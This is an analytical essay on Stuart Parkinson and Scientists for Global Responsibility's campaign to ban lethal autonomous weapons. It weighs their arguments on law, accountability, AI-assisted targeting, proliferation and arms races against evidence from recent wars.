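# Stuart Parkinson's case against lethal autonomous weapons and for a ban

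## Stuart Parkinson, Scientists for Global Responsibility and what they ask for

Stuart Parkinson trained as an electronic engineer and then as a climate modeller. Since 2003 he has run Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a small UK membership organisation of scientists and engineers. He and SGR want a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. SGR also wants the British government to stop funding research that could hasten the development of such weapons.

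A lethal autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An ordinary armed drone is not one, because people controlling it remotely still choose the target and decide to fire. If software did both, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. In his slides *New weapons dangers*, Parkinson (2020) called the decision to kill a "small extra step" for planes, tanks and warships that already have autonomous functions.

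Campaigners differ in how they define the weapons they oppose. When the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, Human Rights Watch (2013) described weapons that would select and attack targets "without any human intervention". Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020) uses the phrase "without meaningful human control", which covers more weapons. If an operator has a few seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes, a human has intervened, but perhaps not meaningfully. Such an operator fails to meet the campaign's standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force. How much the person must know and how many strikes a single approval may cover remain in dispute.

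International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions when they attack. These duties apply to new weapons too, so they cover autonomous weapons even if no treaty names them.

Governments have discussed a specific treaty on autonomous weapons mostly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which exists to ban or restrict particular weapons that states regard as inhumane. Its members agreed a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, a precedent that campaigners often cite, and have talked about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement that most of the others want.

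### SGR and its director

SGR dates from 1992. It had 750 members in late 2018, and by September 2020 it said its membership included "about 600 science and technology professionals". The two figures count different things, because about 16% of the 2018 members were associates, people interested in the ethics of science who did not necessarily work in it. Without them, the 2018 total was about 630. More recently, numbers have fallen slowly, from 589 members and supporters in SGR's *Annual Report 2024-25* to 562 in its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), which gives a year's income of about £81,000. SGR also advertises itself as part of the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. That prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and was unrelated to autonomous weapons.

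Parkinson's interest in military technology began on an industrial placement during his degree in physics and electronic engineering. According to SGR's *Staff and Directors* page, he worked on military engineering projects there and came to question the ethics of the career ahead of him. He took a PhD in climate modelling at Lancaster instead, researched climate and energy policy at the University of Surrey, and spent a year at Friends of the Earth. At SGR he has written or edited reports on nuclear weapons and on military involvement in science, including *Soldiers in the Laboratory* and *Offensive Insecurity*. Much of his recent research concerns the greenhouse gas emissions of armed forces. He came to killer robots as a critic of military research in general, and his writing on them relies heavily on specialists such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

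He may not hold the post much longer. SGR's staff page still listed him as Executive Director in late November 2026, but its *Vacancies* page advertised the job, with applications due by 9 November and interviews in the week of 23 November. SGR gave no reason for the change and had not yet named a successor on its site.

### The documents and the demands

SGR was publishing on military robots well before it asked for a ban. Its *AI & robotics* page lists thirteen main outputs, the earliest of which is a newsletter article by Chris Langley from winter 2007. Sharkey wrote two of them, in 2008 and 2012. Parkinson co-wrote one, as second author.

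That one is *Artificial intelligence* (Simms and Parkinson, 2018), the briefing SGR launched at its London conference in November 2018. Simms and Parkinson asked in its subtitle how little has to go wrong. Andrew Simms, SGR's assistant director, has a background in political economy. The byline reads "Andrew Simms with Dr Stuart Parkinson", and Parkinson (2019) called Simms the lead author in *Autonomous weapons, driverless cars and friendly spies in the home*, a conference report for SGR's journal. The briefing is therefore fair evidence of what Parkinson was willing to put his name to, but weaker evidence of how he would make the case himself, since it doesn't show who drafted which passage.

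Weapons take up only a small part of the briefing, which also deals with driverless cars, facial recognition, home assistants and lost jobs. Simms and Parkinson say outright that they are in no position to offer detailed recommendations on regulation. They make "two urgent calls" all the same:

- Britain should use the CCW to support "a ban on the development and deployment of autonomous weapons".
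- 20% of AI research and development budgets should go on "assessments of the potential benefits and harms" of work in the field, including measures to prevent harm.

The demands are less precise than they look. Simms and Parkinson never define an autonomous weapon, and at one point they give armed drones as an example of "autonomous weaponry". Read literally, that would include remotely piloted aircraft that many armed forces already fly. They also move between remedies. Their introduction mentions wide support for a moratorium, and their conclusion raises the idea of a pause in the spread of AI, especially in defence, while regulators catch up. They then call for a ban on development, which is meant to last, whereas a moratorium or a pause can end when conditions improve. The 20% demand also changed in Parkinson's conference report, where it became "at least 20%" for "understanding and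 preventing misuse", with no mention of benefits.

Two other speakers at the conference, Peter Burt and John Finney, also called for a global ban. Burt had just written a report for Drone Wars UK on British research into autonomous drones, and Finney had co-written a UN report on the ethics of robotics. Both later wrote for SGR's journal, and Parkinson has continued to cite Burt. A year later, in *Threats from emerging weapons technologies*, a talk to a "No to NATO" conference in London, Parkinson (2019) named autonomous weapons among the emerging dangers but left the details to another speaker. His own slides dealt with hypersonic missiles, directed energy and cyber weapons. He also urged campaigners to support a treaty on autonomous weapons and the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

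The demand about research money comes from SGR as a body. In September 2020 it sent the government SGR's *Written Submission to Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy* (2020). The Integrated Review was a broad government rethink of British foreign and defence policy. The submission has no named author, though Parkinson was Executive Director at the time and the notes cite his work. SGR listed five immediate steps on military technology, and two of them concern killer robots:

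- The government should end funding for "research and development which may accelerate the deployment of killer robots".
- It should support efforts towards "an international treaty banning killer robots".

The other three steps concern arms exports and nuclear weapons. Unlike the 2018 version, the 2020 wording does not mention the CCW, so it would fit a treaty that states negotiated elsewhere. It also omits the 20% demand. The funding demand is new, and its scope depends heavily on the word "may". Much work on navigation, sensors or machine vision might unintentionally speed up the development of an autonomous weapon, and Scientists for Global Responsibility did not explain how far the government should go.

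Parkinson gave his fullest treatment of the subject under his own name a few weeks later, in early October 2020, at an online fringe event of the Green Party conference. These are the slides in which he called killing a small extra step. They distinguish drones from killer robots more clearly than the briefing does. Parkinson described drones as remotely piloted aircraft, armed since 2001, and put killer robots under a separate heading with their technical name. He then gave a line or two to each of three objections to military robotics and AI as a whole: damage to international law, a lower threshold for war, and more civilian deaths. Some of his examples, such as the use of drones for assassination, concern weapons that a human controls, so they do not count directly against autonomy. He advised campaigners to support treaties, join coalitions and press for less military research, particularly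 in universities.

Parkinson's latest traceable remarks on autonomy in weapons are in *Future War* (Parkinson, 2024), which he presented at a workshop in Belfast in September 2024. He challenged the idea that new technology will make war clean and green, called armed drones a "gateway to fully autonomous weapons" and warned that over-confidence in AI targeting can lead forces to use more weapons, with no fewer civilian casualties. The summary of Scientists for Global Responsibility's 2025–26 report, which he signed with the two co-chairs, links the rise of AI to "human rights abuses in war" but contains no demand about autonomous weapons. His items on SGR's *News* page up to autumn 2026 deal with military emissions, nuclear weapons, sport and space flight. Others have written about autonomous weapons in SGR's journal, including Leyla Manthorpe Rizatepe in 2021 and Nico Edwards in 2023, both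 on the role of British universities.

### What the 2018 survey can bear

The 2018 briefing also reported a poll in which 97% of respondents saw a medium or high chance of things going badly wrong with autonomous weapons, compared with 84% for driverless cars and 82% for digital assistants. The gap is wider for "high" alone, which 89% chose for autonomous weapons and at most 56% can have chosen for either of the others. On AI in general, 96% wanted more regulation and 82% expected AI to produce a more dystopian future.

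According to the endnotes, SGR polled its members and wider supporters and got 82 replies, so the 97% is about 80 people. Of those who replied, 85% were members, or roughly 70 of SGR's 750 members. Simms and Parkinson present the result as "an expert sounding" from professionals whom AI will affect directly.

It does not deserve that description. People join SGR because they already worry about the misuse of science, and the roughly one in ten members who answered were presumably among the more worried, or at least the more interested. The sample size matters less. With answers this lopsided, 82 people picked at random would give a reasonable estimate for the group they came from, but these people were not picked at random, and a larger poll of the same supporters would have had the same tilt. The respondents were also not experts in the relevant sense. About half of SGR's members came from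 the natural sciences, and the next largest group came from engineering and information technology. Simms and Parkinson do not report how many respondents had worked on AI, weapons or the law of war.

The survey's wording also limits what it shows. SGR introduced it by telling people that AI was "increasingly being planned for and deployed", including on the battlefield. It then asked about the chances of things going "badly wrong" without defining the phrase, so respondents could have had anything from a malfunction to a massacre in mind. SGR did not ask in any of the nine questions whether autonomous weapons should be banned, so the poll does not show that respondents agreed with its remedy. It shows that the SGR supporters who replied were alarmed, more by weapons than by cars or smart speakers, but not that scientists in general shared their alarm.

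### SGR in the Stop Killer Robots campaign

SGR belongs to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it recommends. The coalition lists SGR among its UK members, and SGR's *Affiliations and collaborations* page lists the coalition, with a note that SGR does not necessarily endorse every view of the bodies it joins. The coalition formed in October 2012. It had 87 member organisations in November 2018, the month of SGR's briefing, and now has more than 300.

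Its British branch, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, brought together 15 organisations in 2020, according to Amnesty International UK. The United Nations Association (UNA-UK) hosts its co-ordinator. SGR does not seem to have been central to it. When Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) wrote to the government for the branch's steering committee, the signatories came from Drone Wars, UNA-UK, Amnesty International UK, Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

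SGR has mostly contributed publicity and support. It gave Burt and Finney a platform, put the campaign's demand to the Integrated Review, and ran articles on universities, which the campaign's UK branch investigated in UNA-UK's *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*. According to SGR's *Other documents* page, it was also one of 42 European groups that warned in November 2018 that a new EU Defence Fund would make killer robots more likely. SGR has done more research on nuclear weapons, and Parkinson told his Belfast audience that campaigners for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty had used its reports. The 2018 briefing is still SGR's only report on autonomous weapons.

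The coalition's aim has changed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018) described a coalition formed to "preemptively ban" fully autonomous weapons, which is close to what Simms and Parkinson asked for the same month. By October 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) was asking the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" them. Such a treaty could let some autonomous weapons remain legal under rules, whereas SGR's published demands of 2018 and 2020 mention only a ban.

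## Law, accountability and civilian deaths

In his 2020 slides, Parkinson gave three reasons why military robotics and AI would kill more civilians: more air strikes, faster responses and the "differing fallibility of computers". He also claimed that the technology undermines international law, but his only example was assassination by drone. He listed sources but gave no figures for either claim.

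### Can a machine follow the law of war?

Human pilots fly the drones in the assassination example. Whether such a killing is lawful depends mainly on who the victim is, whether the attacker is in an armed conflict with them and how many bystanders the strike is likely to kill. Handing the final decision to software would not change those facts, but it could make such killings cheaper and more common. Simms and Parkinson warned in 2018 that a drone linked to facial recognition could be used for assassination. These risks are a reason to fear how governments would use autonomy, but they don't show that autonomy itself is unlawful.

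Other campaigners argue more directly that machines cannot make the judgements IHL requires. One of them, Richard Moyes, then co-ordinator of Stop Killer Robots, told a House of Lords inquiry in June 2023 that whether forces may lawfully attack someone depends on context, and that no physical feature settles it, not even carrying a gun (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A farmer may carry one to guard livestock, and a surrendering soldier may still have one on his back. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because a commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the target's military value, which can change within the hour. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal while enemy tanks are approaching it and much less once they have crossed.

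Noel Sharkey, the roboticist on whom Parkinson relies, told the same inquiry about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alley and were about to shoot when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and that if engineers trained it to spare people with coffins, all insurgents would carry coffins. Insurgents do not become civilians by attending a funeral, so the marines may have been showing mercy rather than obeying the law. Sharkey's second point is stronger, because the enemy can imitate whatever a fixed rule protects, whereas a marine can become suspicious if coffins appear too often.

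### Who is responsible for a wrong target?

Simms and Parkinson argued in their conclusion that AI in general could let the powerful "distance themselves further from taking responsibility for their actions". The closest example they gave was automated customer service, which they said insulates companies from the people they serve.

Stop Killer Robots argues on its page *Military and killer robots* that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. In an ordinary attack, investigators can trace the chain of command from the officer who gave the order to the soldier who fired. When a weapon picks its own targets, nobody decides exactly where, when or against what to use force, so it is unclear whether to blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander. The philosopher Robert Sparrow of Monash University gave the argument its best-known form in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He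 argued that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, the more freely a machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the people who built or launched it, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

An invented case shows how such a gap could arise. A commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for two hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. Enemy jamming blocks radio contact, so nobody can recall it. The drone hits a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills the three people inside. In tests, the software had correctly classified 95% of launchers and 95% of lorries.

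Even with that figure, most of the vehicles marked for attack could be civilian. If the valley contained two launchers and 100 lorries, the software would on average recognise nearly all the launchers but also mistake five lorries for launchers, so about seven in ten of the vehicles it marked would be civilian. The same effect helps to explain a figure that Simms and Parkinson quoted, that 98% of the matches from a facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police were false. When software scans a large crowd for a few suspects, even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms.

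Four people or bodies might answer for the lorry:

- The commander knew that farmers used the valley, but not how the software handled long loads. She could have asked for the test results, shortened the search or kept it away from the road.
- The operator entered the search area and time limit correctly. After the launch he could do nothing.
- The programmer knew that the training images included few lorries with long loads. She did not know where the army would use the drone, but she could have reported the weakness.
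- The manufacturer knew the 95% figure and gave it to the army. It could have explained that the share of attacks hitting civilians would depend on the traffic.

The manufacturer knew the error rate and the commander knew roughly how much traffic there was, but nobody combined the two. An accountability gap arises when several people make small, forgivable omissions that together make a bad strike likely. If the manufacturer had hidden bad test results, or the commander had known the odds and launched anyway, someone would clearly be to blame.

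Armies without autonomous weapons have this problem too. A pilot who bombs a lorry because of an honest and reasonable mistake does not commit a war crime, but an investigator can ask him why he took the lorry for a launcher. No person made that judgement about the lorry in the valley. The state that launched the drone may owe compensation, but that would not hold any individual to account.

### Predictability and legal review

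John Finney, a physicist at University College London, linked responsibility to predictability in SGR's journal, Responsible Science (2019). He used a distinction between deterministic and cognitive robots from COMEST, a UNESCO advisory commission on the ethics of science. A deterministic robot follows a program whose results people can predict, so responsibility for its actions is clear. A cognitive robot learns from experience, and its makers can only estimate statistically what it will do. Finney wrote that its behaviour outside the conditions in which it learned is essentially "random" and could be catastrophic.

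Much image-recognition software stops learning before anyone deploys it, and it can then return the same answer every time it receives exactly the same image, so "random" is an overstatement. But nobody can list all the images a battlefield will produce or say in advance which of them will fool the software. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons, told the Lords that altering a tiny fraction of a picture can make software label a banana as a pineapple. Weapons that keep learning after launch are worse, because their software changes after passing its tests. Moyes said he would prohibit those weapons outright.

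Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether each new weapon would break international law, which is harder when the weapon is unpredictable. Reviewers can measure the energy a new bomb releases, but Sharkey told the committee that reviewing an autonomous weapon is "almost impossible", because simulations cannot show how it will behave on a real battlefield and no formal method exists for testing it. Charles Ovink of the UN disarmament office had made a similar point in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from March. He said that repeating the same test may give different results, and that changes to the data or the algorithms after deployment can alter the weapon's behaviour again.

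Few states seem to carry out these reviews. Sharkey said about 12 could do so, and Lord Browne, a committee member, said only eight appeared to. Britain is one of them, and the Ministry of Defence told the committee that the reviews help to keep its weapons lawful. But the ministry publishes nothing about them, so outsiders cannot check this.

### The case for autonomy

The Ministry of Defence argues that autonomy can support compliance with international humanitarian law. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explained the military reasoning to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. An autonomous weapon does not become tired, bored, hungry or afraid, so it performs as well in the tenth hour of guard duty as in the first. It might also aim more precisely than unguided artillery and carry a smaller explosive charge.

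Frightened soldiers may shoot too early. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car is carrying a bomb or a family, and he could be killed if he waits. A robot could wait, since the army would lose only a machine if the car did contain a bomb.

Defenders of the existing law say it already establishes who is responsible. IHL places its duties on people, and the ministry told the Lords that decisions still need a "conscious, accountable human actor". A commander who launches a weapon without good reason to expect a lawful result is at fault, whatever the software does next. In the hypothetical strike, that would mean blaming the commander for not finding out how many lorries the drone was likely to attack.

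This closes much of the gap, and Moyes accepts its premise that the law binds people. He even said he was not "a million miles away" from British officials. But a commander can answer for an attack only if she could foresee roughly what the weapon would do. Moyes would therefore require users to understand what triggers a weapon and to limit the area and duration of its search. Whether these requirements need a new treaty is a separate dispute.

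Stop Killer Robots answers the argument from precision by pointing out that armies can have precise weapons and keep human control. It is therefore usually better to compare the same precise weapon with and without a person approving each target than to compare an autonomous weapon with unguided artillery. Artillery is a fair comparison where jamming cuts the link to the operator, one of the main situations for which armies want autonomy. The coalition also replies that machines lack compassion as well as fear. Ovink told the Lords in 2023 that nobody had yet demonstrated the promised reduction in civilian harm.

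Sharkey and Walker gave their evidence in 2023, and AI has since become much better at interpreting images and context. Software might one day be able to recognise a surrender. But a more capable weapon is not necessarily easier to predict, so the problem of legal review remains.

### AI-assisted targeting

Most of the recent evidence concerns decision-support software, which proposes targets for people to approve. It bears directly on Parkinson's claims about military AI, but only indirectly on autonomous weapons.

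The largest case is the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The defence think tank RUSI wrote in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI had seemingly made the rate possible.

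This is good evidence for Parkinson's first two reasons, more air strikes and greater speed. More strikes can mean more civilian deaths even if AI makes each strike safer. For example, if civilian deaths per strike halve but the number of strikes triples, total civilian deaths rise by half.

Error rates are harder to find. Tech Brew reported that, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in US military tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they don't measure whether the software can judge if an object it recognizes, such as a truck, is a lawful target.

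During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. The detection was correct, but the ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men on their way back from work at an olive press and blew off a third man's arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

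Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that such software makes war safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, and President Trump had already relaxed the rules for American strikes there in March 2017.

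Human review can also become a formality. TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* describes an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza. Its error rate was about 10%, and reviewers spent an average of 20 seconds on each decision.

The worst known case is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. The school had once stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, but it had its own website by the time of the attack, as Air Force Times reported. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on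 Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

An article in Lawfare instead blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since software that proposes targets quickly is most dangerous when too few people have time to check them. AI might also help with the checking, and US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

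The AI-assisted Minab strike complicates the accountability argument. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported in late October that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by then. The delay fits Simms and Parkinson's worry about powerful people avoiding responsibility, and it also suggests that human approval does not guarantee accountability.

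### An autonomous attack

There is much less evidence on weapons that choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza (2026), summarising the New York Times, explained why Ukrainian investigators thought it was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones that emitted no radio signals. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, but they carried small Nvidia computers, and code in the one that hit the city showed what kinds of target it was meant to attack. Investigators believe an operator sent it towards the petrol station and left it to pick out the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

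In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, saying that a person had chosen both the type of target and the petrol station. If so, there is little accountability gap, because whoever sent an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city can be held accountable for it. The drone also seems to have failed at steering, so the case provides little evidence on whether software can tell civilians from fighters. It does show a danger of cutting the human link, since nobody could stop the drone when it went wrong. All this rests on evidence from one side in the war.

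### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful evidence on distinction would come from trials that count attacks on unlawful targets instead of labelling errors. Testers would run the same weapon with and without human approval, in places its developers had not seen, among realistic numbers of civilians and against opponents trying to fool it. They would report what share of the weapon's targets were lawful and how often it fired on people who were wounded or surrendering.

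Armies would also have to publish investigations of real strikes, including the weapon's own records. At present, outsiders often have to take the military's word even on whether AI was involved. When Airwars asked about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a US spokesperson said there was no indication of AI in the targeting.

Good results would apply only to the weapon and setting tested. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles might pass easily, and Moyes already accepts missile defences that work this way. The test would be far harder for a drone hunting fighters in a city.

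Proportionality is harder to test because there is often no agreed right answer. Researchers could give the same cases to the software and to experienced commanders and military lawyers, then see whether its decisions fell within the range of theirs. If the humans disagreed widely, the test would be easy to pass, though human commanders are now held to roughly the same standard. Moyes would object to software that targeted people even if it scored perfectly, because he thinks it is dehumanising for a machine to process anyone for death.

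## Arms races, proliferation and the risk of war

Parkinson and SGR also object to the effect autonomous weapons would have on relations between states. This objection does not depend on whether software can distinguish civilians from combatants, because a weapon that only ever hit lawful targets could still make wars more common.

### A lower threshold for war

In his 2020 slides, Parkinson claimed that military robotics and AI lower the threshold for war, because attacking forces risk fewer casualties and machines do not tire. A government that sends troops abroad has to answer to the families of those who die, which gives it a reason to hesitate. If it can send machines instead, it may go to war over causes it would not have thought worth its soldiers' lives. Tiredness probably matters more once a war has begun, since an army that doesn't need to rest its crews can keep up an air campaign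 for longer.

Remotely piloted drones had already removed much of the risk to attackers. Burt (2019) noted in *Lethal and autonomous* that drone crews work from bases far from the battlefield, and that some commentators speak of "risk free warfare". Replacing pilots who are already safe with software reduces staffing but does not save lives. The casualty argument is stronger where machines replace people near the front, such as infantry or the operators of short-range drones.

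But sparing those people is also a benefit. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line "increasingly held by machines" because Russia has more soldiers. Ukraine did not choose its war, so the threshold argument gives it little reason to keep people in the trenches. Autonomous weapons might even prevent some wars. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* argues that defences such as South Korea's autonomous sentry guns on the border with the North can deter an attack.

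Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns for a ban, doubts that wars between robots would spare people. If they did, he wrote in "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, countries could just as well settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction, so an army that had beaten the enemy's robots would still have to hurt the enemy's people. His view is too sweeping and fits wars of national survival better than wars like the Falklands, which ended in 1982 after ten weeks and about 900 deaths because Argentina's garrison could not hold out.

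Parkinson gave no figures to show that drones have made governments more willing to fight, and Burt makes a similar claim about AI in *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent* without citing a study. Academic work on remotely piloted drones gives the claim some support but also complicates it. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg wrote in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that most scholars expect drones to make leaders more willing to start a conflict. In his wargames, national security professionals responded with more restraint when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make a first clash more likely and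 a violent response to it less likely. Autonomous weapons could well have both effects, since no crew dies when one is lost.

### Proliferation and the chemical weapons parallel

Simms and Parkinson predicted that despotic governments and armed groups would drive a global trade in small, cheap armed drones. They wrote that if states deployed autonomous weapons widely, armed groups would "inevitably" adopt them too. States would pay to develop and mass-produce the weapons, and others could then buy, copy or capture them.

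They supported the prediction with the example of chemical weapons. The United States had used chemicals such as Agent Orange in Vietnam but later backed the treaty against chemical weapons, partly because it came to see them as a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction", more useful to its enemies than to itself. Their source was *Life 3.0*, a popular book on AI by the physicist Max Tegmark, not a history of the treaty. Agent Orange is also a poor example, because American forces sprayed it to strip forests and destroy crops, while the treaty mainly covers chemicals used to poison people.

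The reasoning is better than the example. A powerful state already has many ways to destroy a target, so a cheap weapon adds little to its strength but may add a great deal to a weak enemy's. The powerful state can therefore gain from a ban even though it has to give up the weapon too. Russell makes the same argument using the example of biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and in 1969 President Nixon renounced them because he had become convinced they would make America less safe. Russell thinks small anti-personnel drones belong in the same category, because one person could launch a huge number of them without supervising each one.

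This argument applies to small, cheap weapons but not to autonomous submarines or fighter aircraft, which only rich states can build and expect to find useful. Computer Weekly predicts that the major powers will refuse to join a treaty for this reason. It also points out that China, India, Russia and the United States have not signed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The great powers wanted to keep these mines even though they are cheap and useful to weak armies.

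The prediction also assumes that armed groups would get the technology from armies. According to Burt, civilian research on AI and robotics influences military technology more than military-funded research does. If so, an armed group might get some autonomous technology from commercial products even if every army gave it up. A ban could still keep factory-made weapons off the market, which would matter most to groups that could not build reliable ones.

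### Battlefield use so far

The first widely reported case came from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters the year before. Russell cites this as a sign that fully autonomous weapons already exist. Burt (2023), in *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'*, was not convinced, because the report seemed to rely on what the manufacturer said its drone could do. He was also sceptical about the KYB-BLA, a Russian drone that can fly with or without human control, because nobody had shown which mode Russian forces used in Ukraine. He later advised readers to take all such claims about Ukraine with "a pinch of salt". His caution is more credible because he campaigns for a treaty and would gain from a confirmed case.

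UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, repeats a more specific claim that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy made to *New Scientist* about an attack near Bakhmut some two years earlier. He said ten drones flew towards Russian positions with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry, and his is the only account, so Burt's warning about inflated claims applies here too. But his description of a particular attack with a modest result is better evidence than marketing material. Ukraine's defence ministry does not permit fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets.

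Together with the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, this suggests that both sides have at least experimented with autonomy. Autonomous attacks are not yet the normal way to fight. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) writes that both armies use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide drones to them, but that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived". She thinks hundreds or thousands of them could be operating within a few years. AI also helps Ukraine's interceptor drones, which now make nearly 30% of the country's kills of aircraft and drones, according to UNITED24 Media. Interceptors raise fewer of the campaigners' concerns because they attack machines.

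Some forecasts made around the time of SGR's briefing put the arrival of autonomous weapons too early, and others put it too late. Burt's 2019 article quoted Russell as saying that a working autonomous weapon could be in the field in large numbers within "eighteen months to two years". Russell was describing what a determined group could do, but nobody seems to have done it by 2021, or on that scale since. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2017 that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever, though it used an unusually demanding definition. A Russian ambassador told Russell the same year that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away, but Russia launched the Zaporizhzhia drone less than nine years later.

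Simms and Parkinson gave no dates for their predictions. They were right that cheap armed drones would spread, including to governments that abuse them. Russia, for example, turned to Iran for help with attack drones before expanding its own production. There is less evidence for their prediction about armed groups when it is applied to autonomous weapons. In 2020 Parkinson asked whether a militia had used a drone swarm to attack Saudi oil facilities the previous year, but his definition of a swarm included drones on a pre-programmed flight. A drone that flies to a fixed point chosen in advance does not select its own target. The best-documented cases of possible autonomy involve state forces or those of a government fighting a civil war.

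### Arms races

In his 2019 and 2020 talks, Parkinson concluded that military research on "disruptive" technologies accelerates arms races. Such research often fails, he said, but it can produce an important military advantage. Arms races are hard to avoid partly because a rival cannot safely wait to find out whether a secret project will work. Even a project that fails may lead the rival to start its own. Parkinson said the race to build killer robots began in the mid-2000s and named the United States as the leader in the technology.

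In their 2018 briefing, Simms and Parkinson tried to explain why governments find new weapons so attractive. Before the First World War, they wrote, strategists expected railways and quick-firing artillery to make wars short and decisive, but Europe got years of trench warfare. Air forces later expected heavy bombing to bring rapid surrender, and Western overconfidence in technology helped to prolong the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Simms and Parkinson saw the same illusion in the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014, which was meant to preserve American dominance through big data, robotics and autonomous systems.

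The history is more mixed than this. Some people foresaw the trenches, including the Polish banker Jan Bloch, who predicted in 1898 that modern firepower would lead to stalemate. New weapons also sometimes bring quick victories. In 1991 an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft and guided bombs drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks, but Iraq had nothing comparable. When both sides can build the new weapon, its advantages tend to cancel out, as they have in Ukraine, where drones are widespread and the full-scale war is in its fifth year. Even so, AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that a senior official expects AI networks to speed up battlefield decisions. The First World War parallel is a good warning against counting on a short war with an equal opponent. It also supports the threshold argument, because leaders who expect to win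 quickly have less reason to avoid fighting.

Critics reply that if one side holds back, its rivals benefit. A Russian diplomat told Computer Weekly that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities are "somewhat different". Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". Burt denies that the West needs autonomous weapons to keep up with Russia or China, but does not explain how an army without them should fight one that has them.

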